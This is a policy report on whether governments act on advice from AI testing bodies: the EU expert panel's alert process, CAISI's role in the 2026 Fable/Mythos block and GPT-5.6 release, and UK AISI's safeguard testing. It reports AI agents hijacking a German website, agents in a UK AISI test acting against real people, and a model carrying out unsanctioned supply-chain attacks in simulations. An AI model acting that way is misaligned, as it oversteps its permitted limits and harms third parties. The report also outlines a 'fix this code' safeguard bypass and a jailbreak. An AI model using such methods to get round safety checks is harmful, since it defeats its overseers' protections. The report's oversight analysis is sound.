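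The Office also receives information it has not requested. PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026) that OpenAI filed an incident report with EU regulators after a group of its AI agents took over a German website. The Office also runs an anonymous channel through which staff and contractors of AI companies can report problems and answer follow-up questions. An employee whose company has not acted on an internal warning can therefore take it to a body with legal powers.

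### The EU's scientific panel

Sixty outside experts advise the AI Office. The European Commission announced their appointment on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. They help the Office decide which models carry systemic risk, develop ways of testing them and support national authorities that investigate AI products. They can also warn the Office about a dangerous model.

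The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets rules meant to keep the panel independent of AI companies. Members serve renewable two-year terms, during which they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their judgement. The Commission must publish their declarations of interest. No country may have more than three members, and at least four-fifths of members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway.

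Most of the panel's members work at universities. One member, Yoshua Bengio, also sits on UK AISI's advisory board. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on recursive self-improvement and on incidents in which people had lost control of AI models, according to the European Commission's page on the panel. It met in person for the first time on 23 November, at its second regular meeting.

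The panel is less independent of the Commission. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre run its secretariat, and the Commission appoints its chair after hearing the panel's recommendation. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that one member, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, is also Lead Scientific Adviser. A majority of the panel could still send an unwelcome warning. Members are paid for tasks that the AI Office requests, but the rules provide no pay for warnings they prepare on their own initiative.

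The panel has no independent access to models. If it needs a company's documents for a task, a third of its 60 members must authorise a request to the AI Office, and the member leading the task must show that it cannot be done without the documents. The Office then decides whether to ask the company for them.

### How a qualified alert works

A qualified alert is the panel's formal warning to the AI Office. Under Article 90 of the Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the panel may issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The second ground lets the panel flag a powerful model that the Commission has not yet classified as posing systemic risk, perhaps because its developer trained it with less computing power than the Act's threshold.

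A majority of all the panel's members must agree to send an alert, which means 31 votes if the panel has 60 members. The alert must include a contact at the company, a description of the facts and the reasons for the alert. The panel sends it through a secure channel and can later correct or withdraw it.

The AI Office must decide within two weeks of receiving a complete alert whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93. If it decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the secretariat picks three panel members to advise on the measures. If it decides against acting, it closes the alert. Article 90 says that the Commission "may" use its powers, so the Commission does not have to investigate even if an alert is unanimous. The company has to answer only if the Commission sends it a request.

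The two weeks can become longer if the Office asks for more information, because the alert then counts as incomplete until the panel replies. If the panel sends an alert on 1 March, the Office asks for more information on 10 March and the panel replies on 24 March, the Office has until 7 April, more than five weeks after the first warning. A request for documents would add the time the company has to respond. This may be quick enough for a risk that develops over months, but it is slow for a model that people are already using to break into networks.

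The Office must give the panel its reasons if it turns down the panel's request for a company's documents, but the European Commission's regulation does not expressly require reasons when the Office closes an alert. The Office could therefore consider a warning and decide against it without telling the panel why, and the advice would then not count as heeded by this report's definition.

No alert was publicly known by late November 2026, when the panel had existed for less than six months. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions none, and the published accounts of the August information requests do not attribute them to one. The panel may still have sent one. The regulation requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, but it does not mention alerts by name and makes exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests.

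### The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee

In the United States, Congress has required the Pentagon to look further ahead by setting up an AI Futures Steering Committee. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, required the defence secretary to establish the committee by 1 April 2026 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025).

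Most of its members can act on advice. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it together. The deputy heads of the armed services, four under secretaries and the Pentagon's chief AI officer are also members, and the defence secretary can add others. Members must meet at least every three months.

Section 1535 requires the committee to analyse how AI is forecast to develop over several periods, including systems that approach artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks. The committee must also study what adversaries may do with such systems and plan how the Pentagon would adopt and control them. UK AISI and CAISI have no comparable statutory duty to consider forecasts. But section 1535 gives the committee no testing staff, so its analysis will depend on what other offices and outside forecasters supply.

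The deputy secretary must report the committee's findings to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's legal mandate ends on 31 December that year, which gives Congress 11 months to question the findings or extend the mandate. There was little public sign of the committee's work in 2026. In March, Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) still called it "nascent", and no public confirmation of its launch had followed by late November.

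### Asian institutes and the international network

Japan and Singapore placed their institutes inside existing technical organisations. Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The institute writes guidance on testing AI systems and coordinates work across ministries. In the same year, Singapore made an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University its institute. A university host makes it easier to recruit researchers but puts the unit further from ministers. Neither institute can block the release of a model.

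Both countries belong to an international network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, such as testing the same model in different languages. These exercises can show whether differences between two institutes' results come from the model or from how they tested it. The network has no power over its members or over companies, and a warning shared among members still has to go through each government separately.

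### Closeness to power and independence

A unit close to a leader can deliver its findings quickly. For example, UK AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister in November 2026, and he quoted them the next day. A unit further from the leader may find it easier to report findings its government does not want to hear, as long as the law protects its staff, budget and right to publish.

CAISI has lacked both access and independence. It sits several levels below the president, yet the White House removed its director and officials reportedly stopped its publications. Distance did not protect it, because its position rests on decisions the administration can reverse. The October plan to move three of its senior staff to the White House might improve its access but would not make it more independent.

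Trump's Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal AI policy and reports directly to the president and his chief of staff. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. But it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its influence depends on the president's continued interest and on the powers its leaders hold in their other jobs.

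The EU's panel has the strongest formal protection from AI companies, but it needs 31 votes to send an alert. UK AISI can warn a minister without a vote, and its technology chief could raise a concern with the prime minister.

### Technical and security hosts

A technical host suits work that depends on trust and open methods. Companies may be more willing to show an unreleased model to a standards body than to an intelligence agency, and outside researchers can check the methods the unit publishes. A security host offers staff with security clearances, knowledge of what foreign governments are attempting, and experience in keeping dangerous findings secret, but it also has more reason to withhold harmless findings.

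The United States has both a security unit and a technical one. The security unit is the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Congress has given the Center a basis in law. The defence act for fiscal 2026 required it to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to Lawfare. The technical unit, CAISI, is in the Commerce Department and still had no statute of its own in July 2026. By then, some members of Congress had discussed moving it to the energy, defence or state departments, partly because the Commerce Department's mission to promote growth may conflict with safety work.

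Britain kept its institute in the science ministry but hired from the security services, which reduced the need to choose between the two. The interim director came from GCHQ, and the institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. The institute can therefore publish its methods while its partners handle secret intelligence.

### Voluntary and compelled access

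Developers can voluntarily give testers access to a model before release, when faults are easier to fix. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each list several weaknesses found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. Both units depend on companies' consent, so the law alone cannot explain the difference. Differences in funding and staffing probably explain some of it, although CAISI may also have found weaknesses that the companies did not publish.

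The drawback is that a company can refuse or limit access. It might withhold its next model from a unit whose last report embarrassed it, or give testers three days when they need three weeks. A unit that fears losing access has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to.

Companies can't veto the use of legal powers, but officials must be willing to use them. Doing so can also strain diplomatic relations. Soares (2026) recounts in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. Campaigners urged the Commission to use its AI powers early, arguing that the first three to six months would set the pattern for years.

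The EU combines a voluntary code with binding law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta did not sign, but the Act still applies to it. In Britain and the United States, the testing unit has no equivalent legal power over a company that declines to cooperate.

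## Have American decisions followed the government's own testing centre?

In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold back a third. Senior officials made both decisions, and there is no public evidence that CAISI's findings shaped either. CAISI played a larger part afterwards, when it tested Anthropic's safeguards and OpenAI's model before the companies offered the models widely.

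### From Biden's institute to the May agreements

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration established through an executive order in 2023. CAISI's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Biden's order also required AI companies to submit safety test results to the government. After Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025, the government depended on what companies agreed to share.

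Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025. Its staff went on testing models, although Axios had reported that it would probably turn from AI safety to speeding up AI. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and an agreement to help the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, evaluate AI systems during procurement.

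Accounts differ on why Collin Burns lost the top job after four days in April 2026. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in February, when talks over military use of its Claude models broke down. The Commerce Department described an ordinary change of mind. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still being onboarded when the department chose Chris Fall, and that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. Neither account faults Burns's work. Fall was also technically qualified, having run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

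In May, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the department said it had renegotiated the older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release. Transformer reports that later that month the department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without explaining why. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that testing continued.

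### The executive order of 2 June

The White House planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI in late May but abruptly postponed it. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the version Trump signed on 2 June as nearly identical. Officials had spent weeks arguing over how restrictive the testing programme should be and whether to make it mandatory.

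The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a new process in which CAISI has no named role. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber-defence agency CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to do two things:

- They had to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
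- They had to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

The order also bars using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for releasing a model. The three agencies must consult the commerce secretary, who takes part through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. CAISI's advice therefore has to pass through two officials to reach the people running the process. The benchmarking covers only cyber abilities, so it excludes CAISI's work on biological and chemical dangers.

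CAISI may still contribute informally. Transformer cites reports that it will play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards. But according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, when the White House launched Gold Eagle in July, an initiative to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, it named the Commerce Department as a participant without mentioning CAISI.

### The block on Fable and Mythos

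On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted organisations doing defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They gave it open-source code containing known flaws and flaws they had planted, and asked it to "fix this code". They assembled its answers by hand into scripts for testing the repairs, according to the security specialist Katie Moussouris, whose review appears in The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's frontier cybersecurity AI models*. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

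The warning to the White House came from a company, not from CAISI. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concerns himself. Amazon's point of contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

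On 12 June, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the two models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The Record calls this the first known use of export controls to pull AI software from public access.

The administration cited national security. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick, in a letter seen by Reuters, raised the concern that the models could reach intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia and help them carry out cyberattacks. Officials also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had first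 asked Anthropic to take down Fable 5 within 90 minutes, without giving details.

CAISI may have had relevant findings by then. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and that someone briefed Fall on the model's technical capabilities. But Politico's list of seven officials who weighed in on the response, which Transformer reproduces, does not include Fall. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, after Lutnick sent his order.

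Anthropic disputed the technical case in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reporting that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Moussouris concluded that the researchers had not bypassed a safeguard, because security teams find, fix and test flaws every day. Anthropic had asked her to assess the research, so her review was not fully independent. More than 100 security professionals separately warned Lutnick that taking the best tools from defenders could do more harm than good.

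Despite these objections, the government may still have been right to act. Officials had a report of a bypass three days after the release, and a temporary block would have limited the damage if the report had proved serious. Their worry about foreign intelligence services also extended to Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. But CAISI was well able to compare Fable 5 with older models, and the government has not published such a comparison.

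### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the method Amazon had found. Anthropic says the classifier stops that method in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

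On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. CAISI is part of the department, so this analysis probably included CAISI's tests, but Lutnick did not name the centre.

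Lutnick also had other reasons to lift the controls. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pushed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, Transformer reports. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research. Lutnick might have lifted the controls even without CAISI's results.

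If Anthropic reported CAISI's verdict accurately, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards Fable 5 already had when Lutnick blocked it, which is awkward for the administration. Anthropic gives no dates for the tests. If CAISI reached this view before 12 June, officials either overrode it or never heard it; if it did so later, its advice came too late to affect the block.

### The delay and release of GPT-5.6

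By 25 June, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source said the request was made because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and the administration was still building its testing framework. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

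OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a limited preview. It sent the government the names of proposed customers for the preview and received feedback. The company described the arrangement as voluntary but did not want it to become the "long-term default". Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, it found the beginnings of an attack but could not produce a working one.

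CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared the company to release the model, and OpenAI released it widely on 9 July. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government* says the Commerce Department approved the launch after CAISI's tests, but it relies on the Axios report and so is not independent confirmation.

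The White House denied approving model releases. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. This is consistent with the June order, which leaves the scheme voluntary. But it is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's wish for every relevant agency to approve GPT-5.6, or his public statement that his department had worked to "approve" Fable 5.

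OpenAI's timetable also makes CAISI's effect hard to measure. In a memo reported on 25 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped for a wider release a "couple of weeks later", and the release came two weeks after that report. CAISI's tests may therefore not have changed the date. They would still have mattered if a bad result could have delayed the launch, but outsiders cannot know whether it could.

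### Did CAISI's findings make a difference?

The table applies the first three tests of influence to each decision.

| Decision | Who made it | Did CAISI's work come first? | Did a decision-maker cite it? | Would the decision have differed without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (12 June) | Lutnick, after Amazon's warning | Apparently, by a few days | Not publicly | Probably not |
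| Lift the block (26–30 June) | Lutnick, with Bessent and Wiles pressing for it | Yes, according to Anthropic | Lutnick cited his department's analysis but did not name CAISI | Possibly |
| Limit GPT-5.6 (by 25 June) | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices | Unknown | Not publicly | Probably not |
| Release GPT-5.6 widely (9 July) | OpenAI, according to the White House | Yes, according to one unnamed source | Only through that source | Unclear |

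The fourth test is whether following the advice had any downside for the decision-maker. Blocking Fable 5 took a tool from American security teams and alarmed allied governments, but nothing suggests that CAISI had advised it. Lifting the limits had much less of a downside for officials, because the companies and many security professionals wanted it. None of the four cases shows officials taking an unpopular or expensive step because CAISI recommended it.

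Transformer's claim that the administration had "sidelined" CAISI therefore fits the two restrictions better than the two releases. Transformer also describes CAISI as peripheral to the approval of GPT-5.6, whereas Axios' source credited it with the testing before the launch. Both accounts could be right if CAISI did the technical work and senior officials decided mainly on other grounds.

### What the halt to publication changed

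Officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal.

The administration has some reason for caution, because its new benchmarking is classified and a public report on the same model could reveal what the secret tests measure. The Republican senator Ted Budd accepted that the NSA's expertise was needed but argued that the agency could work alongside CAISI. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he points out that the centre's published work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models.

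CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was nevertheless public by the time Fall resigned in July. NIST gives no reason for the apparent exception. The instruction may have covered only American companies' models, which CAISI often tests in confidence before release. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so an assessment of it reveals no American company's secrets, and warning about foreign systems is one of CAISI's official duties. CAISI may also have published the assessment before the instruction took effect.

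CAISI's unpublished findings still reached officials despite the pause. The centre tested GPT-5.6 around the time of the instruction or just after it, and Axios' source described the tests as part of the process that led to the launch. It is less clear whether CAISI's work feeds into the classified benchmarking. Its findings could reach the NSA through its coordination with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, but no public account shows them changing a decision there. Officials cited coordination problems to explain the move of three senior CAISI staff to the White House, which suggests that the existing routes worked poorly.

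### The argument for political control

The administration's orders and statements contain a reasonable case for letting political leaders make these decisions. Releasing a powerful model can affect banks, power grids, allied governments and competition with China, which are the responsibility of the president and his cabinet, not CAISI's scientists. Political leaders also have access to intelligence about foreign hackers that a standards agency may lack.

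Somebody also has to settle disputes between agencies. In June the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI policy, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. A technical centre inside the Commerce Department could not have settled that dispute. Officials also fear that strict oversight would slow American companies. The June order includes a promise not to "stifle" innovation with burdensome regulation, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has argued that "the risk of not being first is high".

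This is a good argument against giving CAISI a veto, but it does not justify leaders deciding without its evidence or keeping their criteria secret. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, objected that it had "no consistent rules". Critics warned that, without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favour some companies over others.

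The administration had already quarrelled with Anthropic and had reportedly removed Burns for having worked there, so outsiders could not easily tell whether officials had blocked the company's models because of the danger or the quarrel. A published CAISI finding that Fable 5 posed an unusual risk would have strengthened the administration's case.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official communications, which is why the centre is now called CAISSI. The order defines the new term to cover the same technologies as the old one, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The new name therefore gave the centre no new authority.

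Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Clayton. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists three other members: Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and federal personnel office director Scott Kupor. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. The group reports to Trump and Wiles.

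The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. Counted from the announcement, its deadline is 1 February 2027. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the Force's charter also directs it to review how the government learns of AI-related hacks and other incidents, and to suggest ways to strengthen the response under existing powers. TechRadar reports that the administration could extend the work or transfer it elsewhere after the 120 days.

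None of these accounts mentions a role for CAISSI in the Force, although both work on cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards. Lutnick, whose department contains the centre, is not among the named members either. The Force can still ask for CAISSI's assessments, and the senior staff due to move to the White House could supply them, but without a formal role the centre depends on the Force to ask.

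## Has the British government acted on its institute's findings?

The British government has acted on UK AISI's findings about cyberattacks, mainly by warning businesses and repairing its own systems. It has not introduced the frontier AI law that Labour promised before the 2024 election. The best-documented responses to the institute's work have come from AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described repairing safeguards after its tests.

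### Repairs at AI companies

In May 2025 UK AISI began testing the safeguards against biological misuse in two OpenAI products, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes repeated rounds in which the institute's staff attacked prototypes and OpenAI then strengthened them. The two teams met about once a week until the products launched that summer. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or retraining its classifiers.

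Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI early versions of the classifiers that protect its Claude models and patched several weaknesses they found, according to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). After one finding, it restructured the whole safeguard because a patch would have stopped only that attack. Anthropic does not separate the British findings from the American ones, so only part of these changes can be credited to UK AISI.

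*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports "dozens" of weaknesses found at the two companies, but neither company says how many it repaired.

The 2025 cases pass the first two tests of influence, since the findings came before the repairs and the companies credited the testers. Some probably also pass the third, because OpenAI gave UK AISI internal tools and information that ordinary attackers lack, so other people might not have found the same weaknesses. But OpenAI's safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, which might have uncovered a few of those weaknesses. The repairs took engineers' time, but neither company mentions delaying a launch.

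There is little independent confirmation. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mostly refers readers to the companies' own posts, as does NIST (2025). OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end of the work. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* is consistent with this, since the institute's testers needed hours instead of minutes to break a newer model's safeguards. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of that gain came from UK AISI's help.

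The Decoder reports that in 2026 UK AISI's staff took six hours to develop a jailbreak, a way around a model's safety rules, that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test of GPT-5.5. OpenAI responded by updating its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, so outsiders have only OpenAI's word that the fix succeeded. Transformer noted that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list further weaknesses that UK AISI found.

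### Losing access before release

UK AISI can help a company fix a model before launch only if the company provides it in time. In September 2026 Anthropic did not give the institute its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute wrote in a letter that Anthropic had not offered the model to any organisation outside the United States. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Testing after launch can still find problems, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that it comes too late to change the safeguards before launch.

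UK AISI still had some access. It tested GPT-6 Astra shortly before its public release, according to a government spokesperson cited in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. On 28 September UK AISI reported that in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Astra had already launched, so the finding could have affected the launch only if the institute had told OpenAI privately beforehand.

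British ministers spent several weeks negotiating with the US government and the companies for access, including at a gathering hosted by King Charles in Scotland. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that testing would continue, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about how long any arrangement would last. Ministers seem to value the institute's work, since they negotiated to protect it, but a foreign government or a company could easily interrupt it.

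### Exercises and briefings for security bodies

UK AISI ran several exercises and briefings in 2025 for national security organisations and other parts of government. Beaumont, its director, wrote that they helped teams plan for new AI capabilities and coordinate faster in a crisis. He did not say how many there were, who took part or which plans changed as a result. There are good reasons to keep such details secret, but without them outsiders cannot tell whether the exercises influenced the government.

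Ten months later, in October 2026, Narayan said that UK AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the digital and culture department would develop ways to contain incidents caused by AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. This suggests that, even after the exercises, the government either had no settled procedure for such incidents or wanted to replace the one it had. UK AISI had a direct interest because agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made to its testing and the work that remained.

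The institute also gives security advice jointly with the NCSC. In September 2025 the two organisations supported public programmes for reporting ways around a model's safeguards. They warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work and that a developer should have good basic security first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. The influence of such general advice is harder to trace than that of a report on a particular fault. For example, Anthropic described public bug bounties as a complement to government testing ten days after UK AISI's post on the subject, but it had probably started setting them up before the post appeared.

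### After the cyber evaluations of April and May 2026

In April 2026 UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was substantially more capable of cyberattacks than any model it had tested before. On 15 April two ministers, Liz Kendall and Dan Jarvis, wrote to business leaders. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) explained that the most serious attacks had long depended on a few highly skilled criminals, but that new AI models were becoming able to do some of that work. In a separate letter to the Financial Times, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, urged organisations to improve their basic security.

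*Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), by the trade body techUK, links the ministers' letter both to UK AISI's finding and to the wider news that some new models could find weak defences at unprecedented speed. The ministers might therefore have written the letter even without UK AISI's evaluation, though the institute added a measurement from testers who had no model to sell.

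UK AISI then reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. In May it published its faster estimate of the trend in hacking ability. Two responses from other authorities followed:

- In June, Britain and its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, called on organisations to act on the cyber risks of AI. A joint statement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* recalls the appeal.
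- In September, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, published a review of how they were preparing for models with cyber abilities. It warned that AI was speeding up the discovery of weaknesses beyond many firms' ability to respond, according to TLT (2026), a law firm. The FCA found that good controls and human oversight mattered more than the choice of model.

Both responses dealt with the danger UK AISI had measured, but the timing alone does not show that the institute influenced either one. The Five Eyes agencies have their own intelligence, and the FCA could learn about the danger from the banks it supervises.

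Besides issuing warnings, the government has looked for and repaired flaws in public-sector software. At events held by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, staff used frontier AI to find more than 400 flaws, which departments patched. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two government pilots had helped find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities by October. Narayan said that a central monitoring service had helped cut the average repair time from 50 days to eight. Eight days is still much longer than the few hours that the NCSC's Peter Haigh recommended after the Zero Energy test.

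The November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions forced services offline. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack on the department suggested that the attackers had used AI, although investigators had not finished their work. He ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. If investigators confirm that the attackers used AI, the Mythos evaluation will have given the government about seven months' warning. This would not prove that the government ignored the warning, since a determined attacker can sometimes beat a well-prepared organisation.

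The government also committed a further £500 million in the November Budget to testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Spending on this scale passes the fourth test of influence, because ministers could have used the money elsewhere. It is less clear how much they would have spent without UK AISI's evaluations.

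### The change of name and remit in 2025

The institute's close work with security bodies fits the remit that ministers gave it in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute at a security conference in Munich. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and would no longer "focus on bias or freedom of speech".

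Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, told Fortune (2025) that the government no longer seemed to treat bias and discrimination as a priority. He said it had promised to deal with a range of such harms through its own institute, and that it was unclear who would now do so.

Kyle argued that scientists should not decide what counts as bias, because they are not politicians. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he added that the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He also said its work would not change. That seems inconsistent with the explicit exclusion of bias, unless the institute had been doing little work on it.

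Ministers influenced what the institute studied, but the published record shows little sign that they influenced its findings. Under its new name, UK AISI reported that it had broken the safeguards of every system it tested, and it warned the prime minister that AI could outrun human control. It also kept publishing on subjects that have little to do with security in the narrow sense, including how chatbots inform voters, whether models flatter their users, and how much AI improves productivity at work.

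The narrower remit probably made the institute's advice easier to use. Findings about hacking go to the NCSC and the security minister, who already have staff and money to deal with them, while findings about biased hiring software would have needed a different audience. Still, the NCSC would have had good reason to study Mythos with the institute under either name. The drawback is that ministers now receive less evidence about the harms they excluded, and so have less advice to act on.

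### The promised frontier AI law

Labour's manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. By December 2025 the government had not introduced a bill to create them. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) attributed this to competing priorities.

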